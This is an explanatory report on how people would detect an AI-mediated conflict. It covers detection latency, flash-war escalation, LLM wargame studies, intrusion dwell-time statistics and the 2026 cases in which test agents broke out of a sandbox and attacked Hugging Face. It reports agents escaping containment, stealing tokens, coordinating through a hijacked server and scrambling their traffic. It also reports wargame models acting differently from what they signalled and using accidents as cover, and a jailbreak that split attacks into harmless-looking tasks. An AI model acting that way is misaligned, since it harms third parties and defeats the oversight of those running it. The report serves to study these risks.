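# How Humans Would Detect That an AI-Mediated Conflict Has Already Begun

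## How could a conflict begin without anyone noticing?

An AI-mediated conflict is hostile action between states or organisations in which AI systems choose or carry out a substantial part of the acts. Most of these systems are agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools over many steps, for example by running commands or logging in to a service. An agent can probe a network, find a weakness and exploit it in minutes, while nobody is watching. The conflict is unsanctioned if the hostile acts were not ordered or approved by anyone with the authority to approve them.

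People usually notice a war once the first bombs land, even if the attack is a surprise. Hostile acts inside computer networks can go unnoticed for much longer, because the damage may be invisible and the victim may mistake it for a malfunction. If nobody ordered the acts, the attacking side may not know about them either, so two organisations or states can be in conflict without either knowing it.

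### From the first hostile act to a decision

Five events lead from the start of a conflict to a response. Onset is the first hostile act, whether or not anyone sees it. An alarm is an alert, true or false, from a sensor, a program or a person. Recognition occurs when someone correctly identifies an alarm as a sign of hostile action. Attribution establishes which system acted, who runs it and whether anyone ordered the act. The decision occurs when someone with the authority to respond chooses what to do, such as shut a system down, call the other government, retaliate or wait.

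Suppose that an agent working for a foreign contractor breaks into a port authority's network at 02:00. A monitoring program flags an odd login at 02:40. The alert sits in a queue with several hundred others until the security chief reads it at 09:15 and understands that somebody is attacking the port. Investigators need three weeks to trace the agent to the contractor, and the government takes another day to decide on a protest. Detection latency is the time from onset until a responsible person understands that hostilities are under way:

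detection latency = (alarm − onset) + (recognition − alarm)

For the port, that is 7 hours 15 minutes (40 minutes plus 6 hours 35 minutes). The full time to a response also includes the delays from recognition to attribution and from attribution to decision.

The delays need to be treated separately because a remedy for one can worsen another. A more sensitive sensor raises the alarm sooner, but it also produces more false alarms, so people take longer to reach the real one. The delays can also occur in a different order. A port that disconnects its network at 09:20 has made a decision before it knows who attacked, and an automatic pause, which a machine imposes when a preset limit is crossed, can come before anyone has recognised a problem. Some alarms never sound, and the delay then has no upper limit.

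The faster an attacker acts, the more it can do before anyone detects it. In 7 hours 15 minutes, a human intruder might type a few hundred commands, while an AI agent that acts once every five seconds would take 5,220 actions.

### An agent attacks while doing its job

An unsanctioned conflict can start with an ordinary task. For example, a contractor's AI agent might be told to collect shipping schedules by morning. When one source refuses it access, the agent logs in with a password that someone left in a public file. It then finds that the schedules are on a machine it can reach only by exploiting a software flaw, so it exploits the flaw. Nobody instructed it to attack, and each step served the task. In 2026, models from several AI companies broke into real outside systems during tests.

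In such a case, the victim can see signs of an intrusion but cannot tell that nobody ordered it. The contractor's log, a time-stamped record of the agent's actions, could show that nobody did, but the contractor has no reason to read it because the schedules arrived on time. The two sides may not be talking to each other, which would make it harder to combine their evidence.

### Two automated systems answer each other

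A conflict could also begin without any agent straying from its task, if two automated systems follow their rules and respond to each other's moves until they are fighting. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls this a "flash war", after flash crashes such as the one in 2010, when trading algorithms drove share prices down within minutes. Exchanges can suspend trading in a share whose price moves too fast, but Scharre writes that battlefields have no such mechanism (CNAS, 2018). In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) draw on Cold War experience to argue that autonomous weapons would make crises less stable.

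Militaries might build such systems without wanting them. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre described an arms race in speed, in which one side's machines make bad decisions but make them faster, and this puts pressure on the other side to automate too.

Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* (2026), described the loop that could follow. One side's AI estimates a 70 per cent likelihood of aggression and adopts a defensive stance, and the other side's AI treats that stance as a warning of attack. The following exchange between the network defences of two states, North and South, is an invented example of such a loop.

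1. A faulty program at a research institute in South sends a burst of connection requests to North's military networks. North's software raises its estimate that South is preparing an attack to 70 per cent.
2. At 70 per cent a preset rule applies. North's software closes outside links, switches on reserve radars and sends probes into South's networks to look for preparations.
3. South's software detects the radars and the probes, both of which are on its list of signs of a coming attack. It closes its own links and probes back.
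4. North's software enters South's reaction as new evidence. Its designers assumed that a state planning an attack is four times as likely to behave like this as a state that is not. The odds therefore go from 70:30 to 280:30, which is an estimate of 90 per cent. One more round brings it to 97 per cent.
5. At 95 per cent another rule allows North's software to disable the servers from which it expects the attack. South's software replies in kind.

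The mistake is in the fourth step, where North's software counted South's reaction as independent evidence of South's plans. South was reacting to North's probe and would have done so whatever its plans were, so the reaction carried almost no information about them, and the estimate should have stayed near 70 per cent. Designers who foresee this problem can correct for it, so a flash war is not inevitable whenever two automated systems meet. But a flash war can also happen without this error. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments write their red lines directly into drone fleets, and one violation sets off a series of escalating responses, each crossing another red line.

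The duty officer in North would see a burst of traffic from South, and the duty officer in South would see hostile probes from North, each followed by their own side's precautions. Neither would see a malfunction, and both would sincerely conclude that the other side had started the exchange.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by three authors with military and financial backgrounds, argues that making the officers approve each step would probably not help. A commander with minutes to decide cannot check the software's interpretation of events and will tend to accept it, so approval may only delay the escalation. Nobody has the power to halt both sides of a battle the way a stock exchange can halt every trader at once.

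### What the wargames found

No flash war is on record, and the evidence that one could happen comes from simulations. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation that used models now long out of date. Eight fictional nations, all run by the same language model, interacted over 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers weighted the actions by severity, from −2 for de-escalation through 12 for non-violent escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation, and averaged the totals across nations. They tested five models in three opening scenarios (neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

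All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. With the neutral opening, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in one turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern for predicting the jumps. GPT-3.5 escalated even without provocation. Its score over the whole game averaged 20.9 after the neutral opening and 17.8 after the cyberattack, a difference within the margin of error. In the neutral games, nuclear strikes made up 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear escalation about 7 per cent of the time.

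*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used more capable models and a design better suited to studying intent. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, then issued a public signal of what it would do and chose a private action, which did not have to match the signal.

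The models' signals matched their actions about 70 per cent of the time, with Claude and GPT-5.2 at 72 to 75 per cent and Gemini at 50 per cent. Claude's signals were 84 per cent accurate at low levels of escalation, but in the middle range, where nuclear use begins, it did what it had announced only 27 per cent of the time and went further 70 per cent of the time. An overseer who had learned to trust the signals in quiet periods would have been wrong about the dangerous ones. An overseer could also have been misled by GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games, where its median peak escalation level was 175 on a scale that ends at 1,000. In games with a deadline, the median was 900.

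Payne also built in accidents, which work like small-scale unsanctioned acts. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only that model knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and opponents could not tell them from deliberate moves. Some models exploited this. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover" for the deliberate nuclear posturing it planned next. GPT-5.2 launched an all-out nuclear war in two games, and both times it had chosen a lesser step that the accident rule escalated.

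A critic on the forum LessWrong objected in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* that such outcomes reflect the dice more than the models. The objection is fair for comparisons between models, and the 86 per cent is also a product of the design. But the arithmetic behind it applies to real systems. An average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides, and a 6 per cent chance of accident on each move makes at least one accident about 85 per cent likely. Systems that make thousands of moves an hour would need a far lower error rate to avoid the same result.

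Researchers disagree about the source of the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the training text, which contains many theories of threat and resolve but few accounts of backing down. They add that games between models provide data about models but little evidence about crises between humans. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect the rules of the games. Their AI players resolved a border crisis in two versions of the scenario and used nuclear weapons only in a third, in which one side had explicit orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and draw no firm conclusion. Even if they are right, their explanation offers little reassurance, because a military system in service would also have an objective.

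Testing a model in advance may not establish how it would behave. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put each question to eight models five times, with the answer options in a new order each time. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases.

A larger limitation of the wargames is that they have no human overseer and no real clock, so they cannot show how long a person would take to notice a conflict. Rivera's nations learned of one another's actions, apart from private messages, at the end of each day, and Payne's players always saw what the opponent had done and knew who had done it. Neither had to detect an attack or work out who was responsible. The games show that intentions can be misread even under those conditions.

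### Would governments allow it?

Sceptics reply that states keep humans in such decisions and have every reason to continue. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, though Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Payne himself told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Scharre expects warfare beyond human speed to take decades to arrive, and in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, he called it unlikely in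 the near or even the middle term.

The Cold War also gives the sceptics some support, because it produced many dangerous moments but no direct war between the great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) attributes this to successful de-escalation under high pressure, and acknowledges that AI may help crisis management as much as it harms it.

The sceptics have the stronger argument on nuclear launch, but their case is weaker for less destructive kinds of force. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles since at least the 1980s, because people react too slowly. Scharre expects AI to be adopted fastest in cyberwarfare, where no public pledge of comparable weight applies. Software can also influence decisions that humans formally make. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that AI outside nuclear weapon systems may shorten the time for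 decisions in a crisis and that opaque recommendations can bias a leader towards acting.

A promise to keep humans in military decisions does not cover the contractor's agent at the port, because nobody there made a military decision. An unsanctioned conflict is more likely to begin with an intrusion of that kind, since such intrusions have already happened. Such an intrusion could also produce the stray burst of traffic that began the exchange between North and South.

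### Why the starting date is uncertain

The start of a conflict is hard to date even with complete records. Espionage, sabotage and attack all begin with an intruder getting in, stealing passwords, spreading to other machines and leaving itself a way back. Access that lets an intruder copy a power company's files often also lets it delete them or cut the power. Until the last command, the defender sees much the same traces in all three cases. A human intruder at least has a plan that could be discovered, but an AI agent may decide each step only when it gets there, so no plan to cause damage need exist on the first day. It is also difficult to tell a machine's mistake from a deliberate hostile act, which The Forge, an Australian defence publication, lists among the main ways autonomous systems drive escalation.

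The law offers no clear date either. The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force against other states in Article 2(4) and permits self-defence against an armed attack in Article 51, but it defines neither "force" nor "armed attack". The usual test for an armed conflict comes from the 1995 Tadić decision of the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that one exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other, or when there is protracted violence between a government and organised armed groups or among such groups. Courts judge whether violence is protracted largely by its intensity, which they infer from factors such as the number of clashes, the weapons and the casualties, and nobody can count these on the first day. The threshold is lower between states, where many lawyers think a single exchange of fire is enough, but somebody must still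 decide whether a piece of software counts as armed force.

The second edition of the Tallinn Manual (2017), a non-binding study by legal experts whom NATO's cyber-defence centre in Estonia brought together, treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. Peacetime espionage does not in itself break international law. Some of the experts thought that Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, had amounted to an armed attack, but the group reached no common view even though the program's effects were well known.

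A conflict might also begin with an act that nobody ordered. The Red Cross's 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention excludes from international armed conflict any situation that results from a mistake, or from individuals who exceeded their authority, if their state does not endorse what they did. If the same reasoning applies to AI agents, an unsanctioned intrusion might not count as armed conflict when it happens, but might become the start of one weeks later if a government endorses it.

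The measured latency depends heavily on the choice of starting date. Suppose an agent enters a power company's network on 1 March, copies files on 10 March, plants destructive code on 2 April and blacks out a city on 20 May, and the company realizes on 22 May that it is under attack. A lawyer who looks for effects would probably count from the blackout, which gives a latency of two days. Counting from the first hostile act gives 82 days. The later date may be the right one for deciding whether a state can defend itself by force. For an overseer, a person or body with the duty and the authority to stop an AI system, the earlier date matters more, because the agent could have been stopped on any of the 80 days before the blackout.

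## How long do intruders in computer networks go unnoticed?

Most evidence on how long hostile acts stay hidden in a network comes from break-ins by people. Security firms measure this as dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before someone detects them. The longest series of figures comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that organisations hire to investigate break-ins. Its report *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) put the median dwell time for 2025 at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days.

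### Counting the days

Investigators usually know when the victim discovered an intrusion, but have to reconstruct when it began. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2018* (2018) measures dwell time from the "first evidence of compromise", the oldest trace investigators can find. If the intruder wiped earlier records, or the network overwrote them, the measured dwell time is too short. Such gaps in the evidence are common. Investigators could not establish how the attackers had got in for 34 per cent of the intrusions in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025).

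Dwell time ends when the victim learns of the intrusion, whether from its own staff, an outside body such as the police, or the attacker's ransom note. It is therefore close to detection latency, but it is measured in whole days. The port authority that took 7 hours 15 minutes to recognise an attack would have a dwell time of a day at most. Whole days are precise enough for human intruders who stay for weeks, but too coarse to distinguish an AI agent that someone stopped after a minute from one that finished its work within a few hours.

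Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) states that 52 per cent of victims in 2025 first found evidence of the intrusion themselves, up from 43 per cent in 2024. An outside body told another 34 per cent, and the attackers told the remaining 14 per cent. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reported that intruders went unnoticed for a median of about nine days when victims found them themselves and 25 days when victims heard from outside.

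Some of the slowest discoveries involved devices without monitoring software. Companies run this software on laptops and servers, but it usually cannot run on the routers and remote-access gateways at the edge of a network. Attackers put BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden program that lets an intruder return at will), on such devices, and those intrusions lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. If one of them found BRICKSTORM on day 393, it would have no logs from the first ten months and could not tell how the intruder got in.

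The 122-day median also applies to North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false names to earn money for their government. They mostly do the work their employer expects, using logins the employer gave them, so there is no break-in to detect. An AI agent that misused access its owner had given it would be hard to notice for the same reason.

### Why the median fell

Mandiant's median has dropped from over a year to two weeks since 2011. Some of the earlier reporting years run from October to September.

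| Year | Median dwell time (days) | Victims who found the intrusion themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% |

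Better defence explains part of the fall in how long intruders go unnoticed. Far more victims found the intruder themselves in 2017 than in 2011, and the median time for such victims to do so fell from 56 days in 2015 to 10 in 2024. But the share of victims who find the intruder themselves has not risen since 2017, while the median for all victims fell by almost nine-tenths between 2017 and 2024.

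Much of the later fall came from ransomware. Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, so they have to reveal themselves, usually within days. SecurityWeek's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor* reports that ransomware's share of Mandiant's cases rose from 14 to 25 per cent between 2019 and 2020, while the overall median time to detection dropped from 56 days to 24. The median in 2020 was 5 days for ransomware and 45 for everything else. The regional figures also fit this explanation. The median fell from 60 days to 17 in the Americas, where more than 27 per cent of cases involved ransomware, but rose from 54 to 76 in Asia and the Pacific, where ransomware cases became less common.

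Suppose an investigator handles eleven intrusions in a year. Two are extortion cases that last 5 days each, and nine are quiet intrusions that last 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 90, 200 and 400 days. The median is the sixth shortest, which is 40 days. The next year brings nine quiet intrusions of the same lengths, but six 5-day extortion cases instead of two. The median of these fifteen intrusions is the eighth shortest, which is 20 days. It has halved, although defenders took just as long to find the quiet intruders. The average also falls, from 83 days to 62. The investigator would have to report the quiet intrusions separately to show that finding them took as long as before.

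Ransomware cannot explain the whole decline, though. In 2024, 42 per cent of the cases without ransomware were discovered within a week and about 60 per cent within 30 days, compared with 15 and 31 per cent of all cases, including ransomware, in 2018. Some criminals who steal data without encrypting it also announce themselves, by threatening to publish it, but attackers gave notice in only 5 per cent of the cases without ransomware. That is too few to explain the difference, so defenders probably find quiet intruders faster than they used to.

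A drop in ransomware's share of cases may have helped raise the median time intruders went unnoticed in 2025. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 days to 14 to the large number of espionage and North Korean cases, and espionage groups did grow from 8 to 16 per cent of the groups it observed. But ransomware also fell from 21 to 13 per cent of cases, which would tend to raise the median even if espionage had not increased. More victims found the intruder themselves than in the year before, so the rise is not a sign that defenders got worse.

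### The intrusions that nobody has found

Dwell time can be measured only for intrusions that somebody found. An intruder who has been inside a network undetected for three years does not affect the median, and one who leaves undetected never will. Statisticians call this censoring. We cannot tell from Mandiant's data how many such cases there are, but a rough calculation can suggest how much they could change the median.

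Mandiant's published median for 2024 was 11 days, but it covers only intrusions that were found. Suppose that for every 60 found, another 40 stay hidden, and that all 40 last longer than most of the known ones. The median of all 100 would be roughly the 50th shortest, which is the 50th of the 60 known cases, or about the 83rd percentile of the published figures. In 2024, 63 per cent of Mandiant's cases had lasted 30 days or less and 87 per cent six months or less, so the true median would be between one and six months. If hidden intrusions outnumber known ones, more than half of all intrusions have no end date and nobody can calculate a median.

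Finding old intrusions raises the median dwell time. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, it rose from 106 to 175 days in 2017, which Mandiant attributed to police notifying more victims, some of whom had been compromised for a long time. Stuart McKenzie, a Mandiant vice president, called such discoveries a positive development that nevertheless "increases the dwell time statistic", according to Security Intelligence's *Nearly half of organizations targeted again within a year*.

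Mandiant's clients are not a random sample of victims either. Mandiant suggested in 2018 that its clients would tend to be organisations that had learned of the intruder from someone else, because those that miss an intruder are less confident that they can investigate it themselves. That would make the published times too long. The sample also leaves out organisations that cannot afford an outside investigator, and if these are worse at detecting intruders, their absence makes the published times too short.

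The median is also unaffected by the length of the longest cases. If the 400-day intrusion in the example above had lasted 4,000 days, the median would have been the same. The longest intrusion that Mandiant reported for 2017 lasted 2,085 days, or almost six years. Intrusions lasting over a year have become rarer, but they still made up 7.5 per cent of cases in 2024, compared with 19 per cent in 2018.

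Some stealthy intruders are found by chance. Scott Runnells of Mandiant told SecurityWeek that clients sometimes call the company in about a noisy intruder, such as one using their computers to mine cryptocurrency, and the investigators then find a second, stealthier one. In 2021, a quarter of the networks Mandiant investigated had more than one group inside, according to SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact*.

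Intruders can do a lot of damage even when the dwell time is short. Mandiant runs mock attacks on clients to test their defences, and Google Cloud reported that these attackers needed five to seven days on average to reach their goals. The median dwell time was then 10 days, so at that pace most real intruders would have had time to finish.

### SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon

States have more reason than criminals to stay hidden, and two of their operations help us judge how long a conflict between states could go unnoticed. SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. Intruders had access to its systems from at least September 2019. In March 2020 they began adding a backdoor to Orion's updates, which reached about 18,000 customers. They then chose a much smaller number to spy on, including several US government departments. The US government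 later named Russia's foreign intelligence service as the intruder.

One of the victims, the security company FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, discovered the intrusion in December 2020. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. They asked the employee, who knew nothing about it. They traced the intruder to the Orion update and published their findings on 13 December, about fifteen months after the break-in at SolarWinds and nearly nine months after the first poisoned updates.

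*Wired* reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had already noticed odd traffic in late May 2020 from a server running Orion and had asked Mandiant for help. The investigators suspected the software, but SolarWinds' engineers looked for a flaw and found none. The intrusion went unrecognized for more than six months after the department noticed the traffic, even though the investigators were among the best in the field.

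The SolarWinds victims hardly affected the dwell-time statistics. SecurityWeek's figures for 2021 imply that about 15 per cent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated began with the compromised updates, and most of those must have lasted for months. The median dwell time still fell that year, from 24 days to 21.

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that, according to the US government, works for the Chinese state. China denies this. Microsoft exposed the group on 24 May 2023 and said it had been active since mid-2021. In February 2024 US agencies announced that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years, so it first broke in no later than early 2019. The victims ran communications, energy, transport and water systems, including some in Guam, where the United States has large military bases.

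The group was hard to spot because it brought almost no software of its own. It logged in with stolen passwords, used the administration tools already on the machines and sent its traffic through hacked routers in homes and small offices. The electricity and water utility of Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts, learned of its intruders when the FBI phoned in November 2023. The security firm Dragos later worked out that they had been in the utility's network since February, more than 300 days.

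A small-town utility holds few secrets that would interest a foreign intelligence service. US agencies concluded from the group's choice of targets and its behaviour inside their networks that it was preparing to disrupt essential services in a major crisis or war. Microsoft had already reached a similar view with moderate confidence. These are inferences about the group's intentions, and no one has reported that it used its access to cause damage. If they are correct, the group had finished much of the work for a future attack years before any war, and would only have to send the commands to carry it out.

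The group kept looking for new ways in after it was exposed. In January 2024, Mandiant saw hackers it tentatively linked to Volt Typhoon scanning another type of remote-access device for weaknesses, but did not see them succeed.

### What AI has changed so far

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity on its service. In an account published two months later, it attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded.

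The operators chose the targets and told Claude it was working for a security firm on a defensive test. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped the networks, searched them for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit what it found, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. At the busiest times Claude made several requests per second. It also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, among other mistakes, so the operators had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not released the technical traces that would let others verify its report or search their own networks for the same attackers.

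Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign while it closed accounts and notified victims. It could see the attacks because every instruction to Claude passed through its servers. A group that ran a model on its own computers would leave no such record with an outside company, so its victims would have to notice the intrusion themselves. Anthropic did not report when the attackers entered each network, so it is unknown how long each intrusion went unnoticed.

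Criminal attacks have become faster too. One group often breaks in and passes the access to another, which steals or encrypts the data. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, though AI may have little to do with the drop. Google Cloud (2026) concluded that people can no longer sort through alerts fast enough.

That conclusion goes too far. The 22 seconds mainly reflect a new business arrangement: the first group used to sell its access on underground markets, and now it often installs the second group's tools during the break-in itself. Mandiant found hand-offs in only 9 per cent of its cases in 2025. In one case that Help Net Security describes, about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the second group's earliest hands-on activity. A person could have disconnected the machine in that time if somebody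 had taken a minor-looking alert seriously.

Defenders also have less time to prepare. In 2018, attackers began exploiting a software flaw an average of 63 days after its maker released a patch. By 2025, they began an estimated seven days before the patch, on average.

If AI makes attacks much faster, dwell time could fall without defenders getting any better at detecting intruders. An extortion gang whose agents finish in an hour can send its ransom note the same day, and Mandiant would record a very short intrusion. An agent trying to stay hidden would have far more time. If it acted every five seconds, like the agent at the port, it would take about 242,000 actions in 14 days, the current median dwell time.

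Mandiant's view, published in March 2026, is that the vast majority of breaches in 2025 still came from human and systemic failures and that breaches that year were not the direct result of AI. It did find attackers using AI in smaller ways. A program called QUIETVAULT, for example, looked for AI tools on the machines it infected and prompted those tools to search for files that might contain passwords. To avoid detection, others such as PROMPTFLUX queried a language model while running.

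Mandiant's judgement is probably right about most break-ins in 2025, and the few successful intrusions in Anthropic's account do not contradict it. But a break-in can involve both AI and human failure, as when an AI agent logs in with a leaked password. An investigator who later examines the victim's network may see only the commands, not whether a person or a model typed them, so Mandiant may have missed some of AI's part in the cases it investigated. Its judgement is also out of date, because in 2026 AI models broke into outside organisations' systems without anyone ordering them to.

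## How were the AI intrusions of 2026 noticed?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had ordered the attack. Hugging Face noticed it after about two days but could not tell whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI took another week to realise they were its own. Anthropic then searched its records and found four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems, the earliest in January.

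These intrusions are the closest real cases to an unsanctioned attack by AI. Both companies have published dated accounts, so readers can work out how long the intrusions went unnoticed and how they were discovered.

### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI runs such tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that is supposed to have no open route to the internet. The agents fetched the software packages they needed from a shared server running a product called Artifactory.

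The trouble began while OpenAI was training models on other tasks. According to OpenAI, an agent that was missing a file left a note on the package server on 12 May, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the server into a message board. On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. The same day, other agents found six leaked access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users. The tokens work like passwords, and the agents used them to create a repository on Hugging Face's site.

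At about the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed both an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access, but the board stayed in use.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something inside the research network was checking many machines for open ports. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package server as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

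That alert was correct and came within about a day of the takeover. The responders understood much of what the agents were doing but did not treat it as an attack. The evidence was probably easy to explain away because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce signs of hacking.

The agents kept sending so much traffic to the package server that it crashed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, staff found an administrator account that no person had created and add-on programs that let the agents run commands. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July, nine days after the takeover. They then took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and replaced the server with a rebuilt one. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or grasp its importance, although the June responders had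 found it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

The crash exposed the takeover, so agents that had used less traffic might have kept control for longer. OpenAI has since concluded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and a rule like that would have stopped the run in June.

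### Hugging Face detects the attack

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents looked for other ways to pass, and some inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful material. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and shared them on the board. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, a Hugging Face server returned secret configuration data to an agent for the first time. The agents ran their first command on a server at 16:07 and had administrator-level access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours later.

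Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July, before the last action it recovered, which took place at 14:14 UTC that day. If "this week" began on Monday, someone recognised the attack between midnight and 14:14 that day, 43 to 58 hours after the first secrets leaked.

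AI helped detect the intrusion at Hugging Face. The company uses a language model to sort through records from its security systems and separate signs of an attack from everyday noise, and a combination of such signs revealed the intrusion. Detection could have been faster. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT company's summary of a longer account that Hugging Face published on 27 July, reports that several monitoring systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised the priority of those signals or combined them in time. Most of the attack also took place over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

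The attack slowed before Hugging Face had cut anyone off, so detection was not the only thing that limited it. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions from Saturday but only 3,892 from Sunday. A large share of the agents had stopped at the same time, around the start of Sunday, and outside investigators could not find out why.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. On Saturday 11 July, the average was one every 11 seconds. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed, but the agents could replace a failed approach faster than a human attacker could.

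The log contained too many actions to read by hand, so the investigators gave it to AI models, which did in hours what would usually take days. The commercial models' safety filters blocked their first attempts, because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers.

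The agents had also scrambled much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and the investigators had to reproduce the agents' encoding to find the rest.

To reconstruct the attack, investigators relied on logs that the attacking agents had left on a code sandbox, according to an account quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

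Even with this evidence, Hugging Face could not at first tell who was responsible. On 16 July it did not know which model had powered the agents, or whether it was a commercial model or a downloaded one. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. The public still did not know whose agent it was.

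### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, to ask as a customer whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On either date, OpenAI did not yet know that its own models had carried out the attack.

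At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. The alert concerned a new intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI does not consider part of the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and took full control of a host machine. An agent also solved its assigned exercise three minutes before the shutdown began.

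On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. Its own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. These matches convinced OpenAI that its agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

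The match depended partly on luck, because the alert that led to it was about a different intrusion. If the agents had caused no further trouble after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the stolen credentials.

### How long did it take?

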